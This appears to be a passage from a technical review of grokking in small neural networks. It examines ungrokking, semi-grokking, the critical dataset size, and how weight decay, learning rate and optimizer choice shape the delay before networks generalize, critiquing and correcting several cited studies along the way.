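Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) took a transformer that had generalized on sums modulo 113 and continued training it on sums modulo 107. It quickly learned the new task, but its accuracy on the old one dropped at once. When they also trained it to match the outputs of a network that had learned the old task, it kept the old skill.

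In that experiment, training on the new examples moves the weights towards a different task. In ungrokking, the remaining examples all agree with the rule, and the network already answers them correctly. Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting about which they can predict much more, including that it happens only when the dataset is small enough and that it doesn't require new examples.

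### A gradual shift behind the steep fall

To examine the ungrokked networks, Varma and colleagues split each network's logits into a part that follows the pattern of the rotation method and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. Among networks with similar weight norms, the ratio of the rotation part to the memorizing part rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. The split is imperfect because both circuits raise the logit for the right answer on training examples, so the rotation part probably includes some of the memorizing circuit's contribution.

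A gradual shift in strength can still produce an abrupt change in accuracy. In the simulation with two lookup tables, all test answers are right when the generalizing table's strength, w_G, is slightly larger than the memorizing table's, w_M, and all are wrong when it is slightly smaller. At κ = 1.2, and if the squared norm for memorizing grows in proportion to D, the ratio of the strengths is

w_G / w_M = (D / D_crit)^1.5.

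This ratio rises from 0.59 at 70 per cent of D_crit to 1.66 at 140 per cent. The relative strength changes less than threefold, but test accuracy goes from 0 to 100 per cent. In a real network, the balance probably differs from one sum to another, which would allow intermediate accuracy over a narrow range of dataset sizes. We therefore cannot tell from the steep fall in accuracy whether one circuit has completely replaced the other.

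### Partial generalization after a delay

Semi-grokking is delayed generalization that stops at middling test accuracy. The theory allows it but does not require it, because training near D_crit could end with either one circuit or a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits. A mixture should produce middling test accuracy that rises late, because the memorizing circuit forms first. If training always ends with one circuit, each run either groks or does not. A failure to find semi-grokking would therefore have counted against mixtures, but not against D_crit itself.

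The experiment is difficult because networks that start from random weights take extremely long to generalize near D_crit, the threshold varies between seeds, and only a narrow range of circuit strengths gives middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore trained many networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the typical D_crit. They expected that a few would have an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one, so that the two were evenly matched. They used 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, with ten seeds at each.

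Of the 200 runs, at least six clearly ended at middling accuracy, including one that reached 83 per cent. Many others paused at middling accuracy before generalizing fully, some for millions of epochs and some at several successive levels. In one illustrative run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

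Varma and colleagues suggest that such a network passes through several generalizing circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. The drop in norm fits this explanation, although they did not isolate the circuits. It remains unclear why test accuracy spiked several times before settling in the run that reached 83 per cent, and why test loss rose again after 32 million epochs in the run with 1,532 examples.

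The long pauses also cast doubt on the six final results. The run with 1,532 examples would have counted as semi-grokking if training had ended after 15 million epochs. Varma and colleagues expect many of the semi-grokking runs would generalize fully with more training. The runs show a late rise to partial generalization, but the mixtures may not be permanent. The ungrokked networks with middling accuracy are probably better evidence for lasting mixtures, because networks settle much faster when they start from the generalizing solution.

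### The replication by Huang and colleagues

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported semi-grokking in one-layer transformers with widths of 32 to 64, narrower than the 128 used in the original experiments. They trained the models on 2,000 to 4,000 sums modulo 113, with 11 seeds per setting. At width 64, average test accuracy was middling between 2,000 and 3,000 examples and nearly perfect at 3,000. At width 32, reaching a similar accuracy took 4,000 examples. The middling range spanned about 1,000 examples at every width.

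These averages do not show how often individual runs semi-grokked. If six of 11 networks reached 100 per cent and the other five stayed near zero, the average would be about 55 per cent even though no network had partly generalized. Huang and colleagues show one network, with width 32 and 3,000 examples, that generalized only partly and after a delay.

Their critical size of about 3,000 for width 64 is at least twice the estimate for width 128. Narrower networks may need more norm for the rule, or they may learn it more slowly. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, provides a rough check on the second possibility. Across 384 settings of a different type of network, the time to generalize was proportional to

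width^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04).

Halving the width would multiply the time by 1.2, and about 10 per cent more data would offset that increase. Huang and colleagues' narrowest networks needed a third more data than those of width 64, so slower learning may not be the whole explanation.

Huang and colleagues also use "ungrokking" differently, for a network that starts from random weights, memorizes a small dataset and never generalizes. Such a network never learns a general rule that it could then lose, so these runs do not replicate the ungrokking experiment.

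### Two estimates that disagree

The results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile with a single D_crit. Test accuracy was about 70 per cent with around 2,000 examples when a network started from random weights, but with 800 to 1,000 examples after ungrokking. If D_crit alone determined the final mixture, both starting points should give the same accuracy at the same dataset size.

Unfinished training could account for at least part of the gap between the two estimates. Stopping too early makes the estimate too high when a network starts from random weights. A network that starts with the rule may not have lost enough of it when the run ends, which makes the estimate too low. A single threshold between 1,000 and 2,000 examples could then fit both results.

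Good evidence suggests that the runs from random weights were unfinished. The network with 1,532 examples needed about 18 million epochs to generalize fully. If Kataria's power law also held for such networks, generalizing fully from 900 examples would take about 50 million epochs, and Varma and colleagues describe an even steeper increase as the dataset shrinks. They also found lower training loss in networks that started with the rule, which means that networks starting from random weights had not found the best solution available to them.

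Stopping training earlier can make the threshold look higher still. When Singh and colleagues trained networks from random weights on 20 per cent of the sums modulo 107, about 2,290 examples, none generalized within 30,000 steps. They concluded that generalization becomes impossible at 25 per cent or below. But many of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized on fewer examples, after millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalize on the same 20 per cent by training it to match the outputs of a network that had already grokked modulo 113. This shows that a network of this kind can learn the rule from these problems, but it doesn't measure D_crit, because those outputs provide extra information.

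The starting point could also matter permanently, as it can in the lookup-table simulation when κ is above 2. Suppose that κ = 4 and the squared norm for memorizing is proportional to D. For a given total strength, the memorizing table grows at the expense of the generalizing one only if

w_M / w_G > (D / D_crit)².

If a generalizing network still has a memorizing table a quarter as strong as the rule, it ungroks only when the dataset is smaller than half of D_crit. If a memorizing network has a generalizing table a quarter as strong as its memorizing one, it generalizes only when the dataset is larger than twice D_crit. The two experiments would then give thresholds that differ by a factor of four, and longer training would not make them converge.

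Physicists use the term hysteresis for this dependence on the past. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) demonstrated it in small linear networks with weight decay. A network that started from random weights found the best solution within about ten epochs. When a network started from a solution that had learned only one of two features, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the other. The random noise from training on small batches eventually pushed it out, and the waiting time rose exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate.

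This is only an analogy for the gap in D_crit, because Ersoy and Wiesner created the traps by changing weight decay, not dataset size. Varma and colleagues also used the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from sampling minibatches. A similar barrier could therefore hold their networks for much longer, although many did eventually leave their plateaus.

A third possibility is that the two kinds of run learn different generalizing circuits. Training on all 12,769 sums may produce an efficient version of the rule, while training on 2,000 sums from random weights may first produce a less efficient one with a larger norm. If the squared norm for memorizing is proportional to D, doubling the generalizing circuit's squared norm doubles the critical dataset size. A norm about 50 per cent larger would therefore explain the whole gap.

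Networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* cites work by Zhong and colleagues that documents different mechanisms for the task. The sudden drop in norm at the end of a plateau also suggests that the network has switched to a circuit that needs less norm to produce the same logits. A direct test would compare the norms of the generalizing circuits from the two experiments at equal logits.

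In the lookup-table simulation, the two fixed tables coexist only below κ = 2, where every starting point leads to the same mixture, so lasting mixtures are hard to reconcile with permanent dependence on the starting point. If both experiments really ended in stable mixtures, the simulation cannot explain the gap, and there must be several generalizing circuits or some interaction that the simulation leaves out.

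### One winner or both

If the outcome depends on whether a network learns to memorize or to generalize faster, networks near the kinetic threshold should split into a group that memorizes and a group that generalizes, as they did in Nguyen and Reddy's in-context task. If it depends instead on a balance between the penalties on the two solutions, a network can end up with a mixture of both and an accuracy anywhere in between.

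In practice, the spread of final accuracies does not distinguish the two theories well. Only a few of the 200 networks clearly ended at intermediate accuracies, so the accuracies look more like two groups than an even spread. But a balance of penalties could also produce this pattern, because each seed has its own threshold and accuracy changes steeply around it. Some of Nguyen and Reddy's networks also settled at intermediate accuracies when the labels in each context were balanced.

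Ungrokking is a better test because the generalizing circuit is already complete when the smaller dataset is introduced, so the outcome doesn't depend on which circuit forms first. A theory based only on learning speed doesn't explain why the network would abandon a rule that fits all its examples, whereas the efficiency argument does.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used methods from physics to find out how sharp the transition is. They treated the modulus as the size of a physical system and compared modular addition at different sizes. Their results strongly favour a true transition over a smooth crossover. They could not determine whether it is first-order, meaning that two competing states can coexist and the result can depend on the starting point.

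An earlier theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel describes grokking as a first-order transition. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), their simulations showed both hysteresis and mixed states. If this also held near D_crit, it could explain why middling accuracy appears at different dataset sizes from different starting points. However, Ersoy and Wiesner note that later work by Zhang and colleagues found no barrier of the kind Rubin's group proposed.

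### Rules and exceptions in the same network

Experiments with wrong labels give clearer examples of both solutions in one network. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. In their main example, they trained on half of all sums, about 4,700, and 35 per cent of these had random labels.

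Without weight decay, the network answered nearly all the unseen sums correctly and also reproduced nearly all the wrong training labels. Doshi and colleagues call this phase "coexistence". They could tell the two solutions apart because the neurons that compute the rule have weights that vary in regular waves. When they removed the least regular neurons, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but still applied the rule. Removing the most regular neurons first lowered test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

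With weight decay at λ = 5, the network memorized only some of the wrong labels. At λ = 15, it memorized none and gave the true sums instead, so training accuracy stayed near 65 per cent while test accuracy reached 100 per cent. The logits for mislabelled examples had two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true sum. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label was higher. At λ = 5, the two peaks were similar in height, and at λ = 15, the peak at the true sum was much higher.

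These networks show that memorizing and generalizing circuits can work side by side, but they don't show that equal efficiency causes such mixtures. The rule cannot produce the wrong labels, so a network must memorize them to fit all its training data. In semi-grokking, by contrast, either circuit alone could fit the training data.

Doshi and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay allowed networks to generalize from a smaller share of the sums. This seems to conflict with the ungrokking results, where weight decay did not move the threshold. But their standard runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so stronger weight decay may have helped more networks generalize within that limit. They also used squared error. Finally, training with wrong labels trades off fitting the exceptions against keeping the weights small, which is not the tradeoff that defines D_crit.

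At λ = 20, the network first generalized, but then its training and test accuracy both fell to the level of random guessing. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting. The weights had shrunk almost to zero, so the network had not returned to memorization. They saw this only with adaptive training algorithms such as Adam and with certain activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their inputs). It did not occur with ReLU, the most common activation function, or with cross-entropy loss.

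*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy with plain gradient descent, so this does not always require an adaptive algorithm. Its 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 used different learning rates and weight decays. A run counted as forgetting if its training accuracy passed 90 per cent but ended below it, whether or not the network had generalized first. In one example, training accuracy peaked at 95 per cent and ended at 20 per cent.

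### Later losses of generalization

Networks can also lose the rule while still fitting an unchanged dataset. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, average test accuracy fell from 97 to 68 per cent. Both accuracies remained above chance, which is 10 per cent for the digits and below 1 per cent for the sums, although the abstract describes the drops as a return to chance.

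| Loss of generalization | Change in the data | Training accuracy afterwards | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrokking (Varma and colleagues) | Examples removed | 100% | Present, but its strength hardly matters |
| Forgetting (Doshi and colleagues) | None | Random guessing | Very strong |
| Anti-grokking (Prakash and Martin) | None | 100% | None |

Anti-grokking resembles ungrokking in its accuracy curves, but the circuit-efficiency argument does not predict it, because it occurs without weight decay and with a dataset of fixed size. Prakash and Martin link it to a few weights that become abnormally large. With a small amount of weight decay (λ = 0.01), the digit network's test accuracy fell only slightly.

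The transformer's internal structure also suggests that the collapse damaged the rule's circuit rather than completely replacing it with a lookup table. The collapsed network still used the same rotation frequencies as before, but in the layer that encodes the input numbers, the strongest frequency's share of the total signal had fallen from about 22 to 2 per cent.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same sequence of memorization, generalization and decline in a GPT-2 model. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more gradual decline in a shallow network and attributes it to growing instability in the weights. Neither result depends on reducing the training data.

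Weight decay does not always prevent a late collapse. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) trained 20 networks on modular arithmetic for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four strengths of weight decay. Four networks lost their accuracy, none at λ = 0.1, one at 0.5, two at 1 and one at 2. Five runs at each strength are too few to establish a trend.

Networks can also lose in-context learning while training on unchanged data, but in that case memorizing can give a lower training loss. None of these later experiments removes examples from the training set of a network that already generalizes, so the evidence for ungrokking still comes mainly from Varma and colleagues.

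## What weight decay and learning rate do to the grokking time

In the ungrokking experiments, the strength of weight decay hardly affected the dataset size at which networks lost the rule. Weight decay has a much larger effect on how long a network takes to grok, and so does the learning rate.

### A clock driven by weight decay

Once a network has fitted its training data, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is small. If weight decay is then the only force that matters, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. This multiplies the squared norm, V = ‖θ‖², by (1 − ηλ)², which is close to 1 − 2ηλ. After t further steps,

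V(t) ≈ V_mem exp(−2ηλt),

where V_mem is the squared norm at memorization. If the network generalizes when V has fallen to some lower value V_post, then

delay ≈ log(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ).

Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. The delay depends less on the norms, which enter the formula through a logarithm. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a tenfold drop in V takes about 1,150 steps and a hundredfold drop about 2,300. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the delay only by changing V_mem or V_post.

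### A sweep over weight decay

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* provides data for testing this formula. Its one-layer transformers trained on half of the sums in addition modulo 97 (about 4,700), with η = 0.001 and ten seeds at each of eight weight decay strengths. At four of these strengths, every network grokked. The measured delays below are approximate because they are worked back from the paper's norm-adjusted times.

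| λ | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,950 | 4,190 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 1 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,140 | 990 |

The predictions are within about 20 per cent of the measurements, without any fitted constant.

The paper's formula uses ηλ where this one uses 2ηλ. The paper defines V as the squared norm but uses the decay rate of the norm itself. Squaring its update rule gives 2ηλ, and this correction reverses one of its conclusions. In ten runs at λ = 1, V approached a constant at a rate of about 0.0014 per step. The paper compares this with a rate of 0.001 for weight decay alone and concludes that AdamW shrinks V 41 per cent faster. The correct rate for weight decay alone is 0.002, so AdamW actually shrinks V 30 per cent more slowly.

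The simple law still works well at λ = 1 because two errors partly cancel. At the measured rate, V would have needed about 1,250 steps to reach its final value, but the networks generalized after about 1,000, before V had fallen that far.

At λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, none of the 20 networks generalized within 15,000 steps. The paper attributes this to the lack of a gap between the two norms. But a tenfold drop in V would take about 115,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and more than a million at λ = 0.001, so the runs were far too short to show whether these networks would grok. At λ = 0.01, V had already fallen by 19 per cent, not much less than the roughly 25 per cent the law predicts for 15,000 steps.

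The law fails in a different way when weight decay is very strong. At λ = 2, V had already fallen to about 600 at memorization and fell no further, so the law predicts almost no delay. Yet only three of ten networks generalized, after about 44,000 steps on average. At λ = 5, none did, and the paper lists no norm at memorization, presumably because the networks never fitted the training data. The derivation does not apply here because the loss gradient must keep counteracting weight decay to fit the examples.

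### Learning rates, tasks and dataset sizes

Since only the product ηλ appears in the law, the learning rate should have the same effect as weight decay. In a sweep at λ = 1, the average time to grok was 840 steps at η = 0.002, 1,760 at 0.001, 5,280 at 0.0005 and about 100,000 at 0.0001. The first halving of η fits the law well, but the full twentyfold reduction made grokking about 120 times slower.

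*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that a straight line in 1/η fits these times with an R² of 0.92, but the line gives negative grokking times at the two highest learning rates, so the fit is poor evidence that grokking time is proportional to 1/η. A change in the norms is also unlikely to explain the slowdown. If most of the 100,000 steps came after memorization, V_mem would have to be hundreds of millions of times V_post for the formula to hold. The paper gives neither the norms nor the memorization times for these runs, so the cause remains unclear.

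The law also underestimates the delay for multiplication modulo 97. V fell from 9,622 to 394, which should take about 1,600 steps under the law, but the delay was 3,320 steps.

Another sweep varied the prime but always trained on half of the sums, so the number of examples varied too. The pattern appeared for three of the seven primes.

| Prime | Training examples | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
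|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,404 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,090 |
| 97 | 4,704 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 8,064 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 590 |

V_mem fell as the dataset grew, probably because the networks took longer to memorize more examples (250 steps at prime 53 and 1,086 at prime 127), which gave weight decay more time to shrink the weights. V_post rose with dataset size, and the smaller gap between the two accounts for part of the shorter delay. But the measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay fell by a factor of only 1.7. Larger datasets must therefore also speed up generalization in some way that the norms do not capture, unless the larger number of symbols explains the difference.

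### Why the optimizer changes the rate

Under AdamW, gradient updates can increase the weight norm after memorization while weight decay reduces it. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so these updates do not shrink in proportion to the gradient.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured how fast log V falls between memorization and generalization. In 39 runs of a one-layer transformer, the median rate was only 0.24 times the simple rate of 2ηλ. The fraction was 0.21 in MLPs, and 0.37 and 0.18 in two versions of a two-layer transformer. They therefore write

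delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ),

where κ is the measured fraction and V* is the value of V at which the network generalizes. V* is higher than the value at which V finally settles.

They estimated κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from one combination of settings and kept both fixed. The formula predicted the delays of 26 runs at other learning rates and weight decays with an average error of 18 per cent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. This is about as accurate as such a formula can be, since runs that differed only in their seeds varied by about 20 per cent. The formula was less accurate for other primes, and at prime 53 the average error was 67 per cent.

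A rate of one quarter is much slower than the 70 per cent found in the earlier sweep. The fitting method explains a small part of the gap. The earlier fit measured how fast V approached a constant, while Truong and colleagues fitted a straight line to log V, which flattens as V nears a floor. In their main setting, V fell from about 11,900 at memorization to 2,300 at generalization and 480 at the end. A floor of 480 would slow the fall of log V by about 20 per cent at most before the network generalized. The cross-entropy gradient probably accounts for much of the rest, because it keeps pushing the weights up.

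That main setting also used addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The simple law, with the final V as its end point, would predict about 1,600 steps, but the calibrated formula gives about 3,100. The close match in the weight decay sweep therefore does not hold even for a similar network with the same settings. The delay's dependence on the settings is closer to the simple law. It was proportional to η^(−1.02) and λ^(−1.26), with uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.21 in the exponents.

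The way weight decay enters the update matters too. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which subtracts ηλ times each weight directly from that weight. Coupled weight decay instead adds λ times each weight to the gradient. The two have the same effect in plain gradient descent, but not with momentum, where each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous step. Momentum repeats each coupled decay term with strengths β, β², β³ and so on, which brings the term's total effect to 1/(1 − β) times its original size.

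Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this case exactly for linear models trained on the whole dataset at every step. As in Xu and colleagues' regression model, only weight decay acts in the directions that the training data leave free. When it is weak, the weights shrink there by a fraction of about

- ηλ/(1 − β) per step with coupled weight decay
- ηλ per step with decoupled weight decay.

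At β = 0.9, the same η and λ therefore produce a tenfold difference in speed, so comparing values of λ between papers that use different algorithms is risky.

The number of examples does not appear in either rate. More examples leave fewer free directions and can change how far the weights have to shrink, but not how fast they shrink. This agrees with the regression model, where the amount of data hardly affected the generalization time.

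Kim also trained a small nonlinear network on addition modulo 17 with coupled weight decay and 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90 per cent test accuracy, the grokking time was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All the runs used a single seed, and the theory does not cover AdamW.

The choice of optimizer can also determine whether the network memorizes. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, plain gradient descent with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 drove V almost to zero before the network had fitted its training data. AdamW enlarges small gradients, which allows the network to memorize despite the same weight decay.

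### Smaller exponents in a larger sweep

Kataria's sweep, which earlier supplied the exponents for width and dataset size, also varied η from 0.001 to 0.03 and λ from 0.1 to 3. The networks were MLPs that learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that did not break down, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Across these, the best-fitting power law was

time to generalize ∝ width^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

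where D is the share of all problems in the training set. Doubling the weight decay thus makes generalization about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the learning rate 1.4 times. The simple law predicts a factor of two for each. Doubling the training share makes it about four times as fast.

Several features of the regression could make its exponents smaller than 1. One is that it counts time from the start of training, whereas the law describes only the delay after memorization. In the transformer sweep described above, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 shortened the delay about twelvefold, but the total time fell only sixfold, from 12,700 steps to 2,100, because memorization took about 1,100 steps instead of 600. Between these two points, the exponent for λ is −1.09 for the delay and −0.78 for the total time.

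The regression also leaves out runs that did not generalize within 150,000 steps. These were most common at λ = 0.1, where fewer than 60 per cent of networks grokked. Because the slowest runs at weak weight decay are missing, the regression understates the effect of weight decay. Kataria also fitted a model that includes the unfinished runs. Its coefficients had the same signs, but the paper does not list their sizes.

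A single exponent also averages over very different settings. When the training set contains 97 per cent of the problems, a network may generalize almost as soon as it fits the data, leaving little delay for weight decay to shorten. Adding interactions between the settings to the regression raised R² from 0.73 to 0.82, and one interaction showed that weight decay matters less when the training share is larger. If the regression used natural logarithms, the exponent for λ changes by about 0.45 between the smallest and largest shares.

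The networks used AdamW, which does not follow the simple law exactly. The R² of 0.73 also leaves more than a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the time unexplained. The exponents summarize this set of runs as a whole and do not rule out a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) within any single setting.

The strong effect of dataset size D on the grokking delay is harder to explain if weight decay alone sets the delay. If the weight norms at memorization and generalization did not change with D, weight decay would produce the same delay at every dataset size.

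### Is there a norm that grokking requires?

Both versions of the delay law assume that grokking happens when the norm reaches a certain value. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues examined whether the network has to reach that value to grok. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 59 with AdamW and recorded the norm (not its square) when test accuracy passed 90 per cent.

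At a weight decay of λ = 1, the network's norm when it grokked was between 54.8 and 56.4 for training sets from 30 to 65 per cent of the sums, or about 1,040 to 2,260 examples. Changing the learning rate tenfold at λ = 3 changed this norm by less than 1 per cent, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. Stronger weight decay lowered the norm, from 63 at λ = 0.3 to 49 at λ = 3, and larger primes raised it. For a given prime and weight decay, the network thus seems to grok when its norm falls to a fixed threshold.

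To test this, they held the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6, its value at grokking in runs without this constraint. They did so by rescaling all the weights after every training step once the network had memorized the training data. If grokking required a norm of 54.6, networks held above it would never generalize.

| Held norm | Relative to free runs | Median steps to grok, η = 0.001 | Median steps to grok, η = 0.008 |
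|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at all four norms, but took much longer at the higher ones. In a finer sweep, the time grew exponentially between 0.85 and 1.25 times the free value, roughly doubling with each additional 0.1. The increase was less steep at 1.30. At η = 0.001, no network held at that norm grokked within 20,000 steps, but all of them did within 160,000, so a shorter experiment would have made the high norm appear to prevent grokking.

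Networks whose weight norm was held at 54.6 generalized at about the same time as networks whose norm was free to change, so the rescaling itself did not cause the delay. Rescaling the weights only once also had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

These results rule out a single required norm within the tested range. Free runs probably generalize at nearly the same norm because generalization speeds up steeply as the norm falls, so most of the progress happens near the end of the descent, where the norm is close to the level that weight decay maintains. V* in the delay formula is therefore a useful marker of when a free run will generalize, but not a condition for generalizing.

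The exponential may arise because larger weights produce larger margins between the correct logit and the others. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m) with the margin m, so less gradient remains to strengthen the generalizing circuit. However, AdamW's rescaling of gradients should weaken this effect, and Truong and colleagues do not derive the exponent.

Another proposed explanation, that smaller weights make each update larger relative to the weights, does not fully account for these results. If only this ratio mattered, raising η eightfold should have had a greater effect than changing the norm by a factor of 1.5. But raising η shortened the grokking time by a factor of 3.2 at most, while changing the norm altered it 19-fold at η = 0.001.

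In the first-passage study, Truong and colleagues froze the norm at its value at memorization in three runs and removed weight decay at memorization in three others. None of the six grokked, while all three ordinary runs did, so they concluded that the norm has to fall for a network to grok. The later experiments suggest that the frozen runs may have been too short. But the frozen runs had a norm of about 109, which is 2.3 times the norm at which ordinary runs generalized, and the later experiments went only up to 1.3 times. Whether a network would eventually grok at such a high norm remains untested.

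The weights in the six failed runs had also turned by only 10 to 13 degrees from their direction at memorization, compared with about 47 degrees in the ordinary runs when they generalized. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change their direction, and in many networks it doesn't change any of the answers either. A falling norm can therefore set the pace of grokking, but the network still has to change what it computes to generalize.

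How well the norm predicts the timing depends on the architecture and the task. An attention network without layer normalization also grokked at every norm tested, but its grokking time rose about twice as steeply on the logarithmic scale. Layer normalization rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, so making the earlier weights larger hardly changes the output. In networks with it, the total norm at grokking varied with the size of the training set, and only the norm of the final output layer stayed nearly constant. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits in a longer string, the norm at grokking also changed with the amount of data.

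The argument for D_crit is no weaker without the idea of a required norm, because it compares the norms that two circuits need to produce equally large logits. If the total norm is fixed, the more efficient circuit can produce larger logits and therefore a lower training loss, so training can still favour the generalizing circuit.

### How fast, and at which dataset size

When experiments are limited in length, a change in how fast networks generalize can easily look like a change in the dataset sizes that allow them to generalize.

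Suppose that Kataria's exponents hold and that every network trains for T steps. At a fixed width and learning rate, the smallest training set that leads to generalization in time is then proportional to

λ^(−0.31) × T^(−0.49).

Making weight decay ten times weaker doubles this dataset size, and training four times as long halves it. An observed threshold can therefore depend strongly on weight decay even if D_crit does not. The formula cannot hold all the way down to D_crit, because the time to generalize rises more steeply on small datasets.

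Weight decay should also move the kinetic threshold, which does depend on speed. In the transformer sweep, stronger weight decay slowed memorization and sped up generalization, so the two should take equal time at a smaller dataset size.

Some studies report a minimum weight decay for grokking, which seems to contradict the prediction that D_crit does not depend on the strength of weight decay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* trained a four-layer transformer on half of the sums modulo 97 and found that half of the networks grokked at a weight decay of λ = 0.0158. With four arithmetic operations pooled and 10,000 epochs of training, this boundary was 0.0077 for the smaller of two transformers and 0.0128 for the larger. For other architectures trained on addition for the same number of epochs, it ranged from 0.0144 to 0.0511.

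Limited training time can produce a boundary in this range. With batches of 512, 10,000 epochs are roughly 100,000 steps. If V has to fall tenfold at the simple rate with η = 0.001, the weakest weight decay that is fast enough is

λ ≈ 2.3 / (2 × 0.001 × 100,000) ≈ 0.012.

At a quarter of the simple rate, the boundary would be about 0.046. The observed boundaries fall roughly between these values or slightly below them. The paper itself derives a boundary of 0.0124 from the length of training, but it uses a decay rate of 18.6 times ηλ, which it fitted to one run and which is far faster than the rates in the other studies. Only three of its five seeds gave a boundary consistent with the measured one.

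Kataria proposes a boundary near λ = 1, below which generalization is suppressed "regardless of training duration", but the runs do not support so strong a claim. None lasted longer than 150,000 steps, and some networks grokked well below the proposed boundary. In one setting with λ = 0.1, all five seeds generalized, after about 13,000 steps on average. Near the edge of the region where networks grokked, random variation between seeds could determine whether a network grokked before training ended, as expected if the boundary depended on training length.

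The datasets in both studies were also fairly large. The smallest in Kataria's sweep had about 2,800 examples, and the transformers were trained on about 4,700. Varma and colleagues put D_crit below 1,500 for their own transformer on addition modulo 113. If the value is similar for these networks, their datasets were all above it, and the theory predicts that the networks will eventually generalize even with weak weight decay. Neither study measured how the smallest dataset sufficient for generalization changes with λ when training lasts long enough. A fair comparison would train each network for a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), so that weight decay has the same total effect in every run.

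However, longer training might not make every run generalize. Prieto and colleagues found that without weight decay, rounding errors can reduce the gradient to zero before the network generalizes, and this can also happen when weight decay is very weak.

The failures at very strong weight decay have another cause. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, all of a network's attention heads became identical at λ = 10, and in the sweep modulo 97, networks no longer grokked reliably at λ = 2. The argument for D_crit applies only when both solutions can fit the training data. If weight decay is too strong for the network to fit the data, more training will not help.
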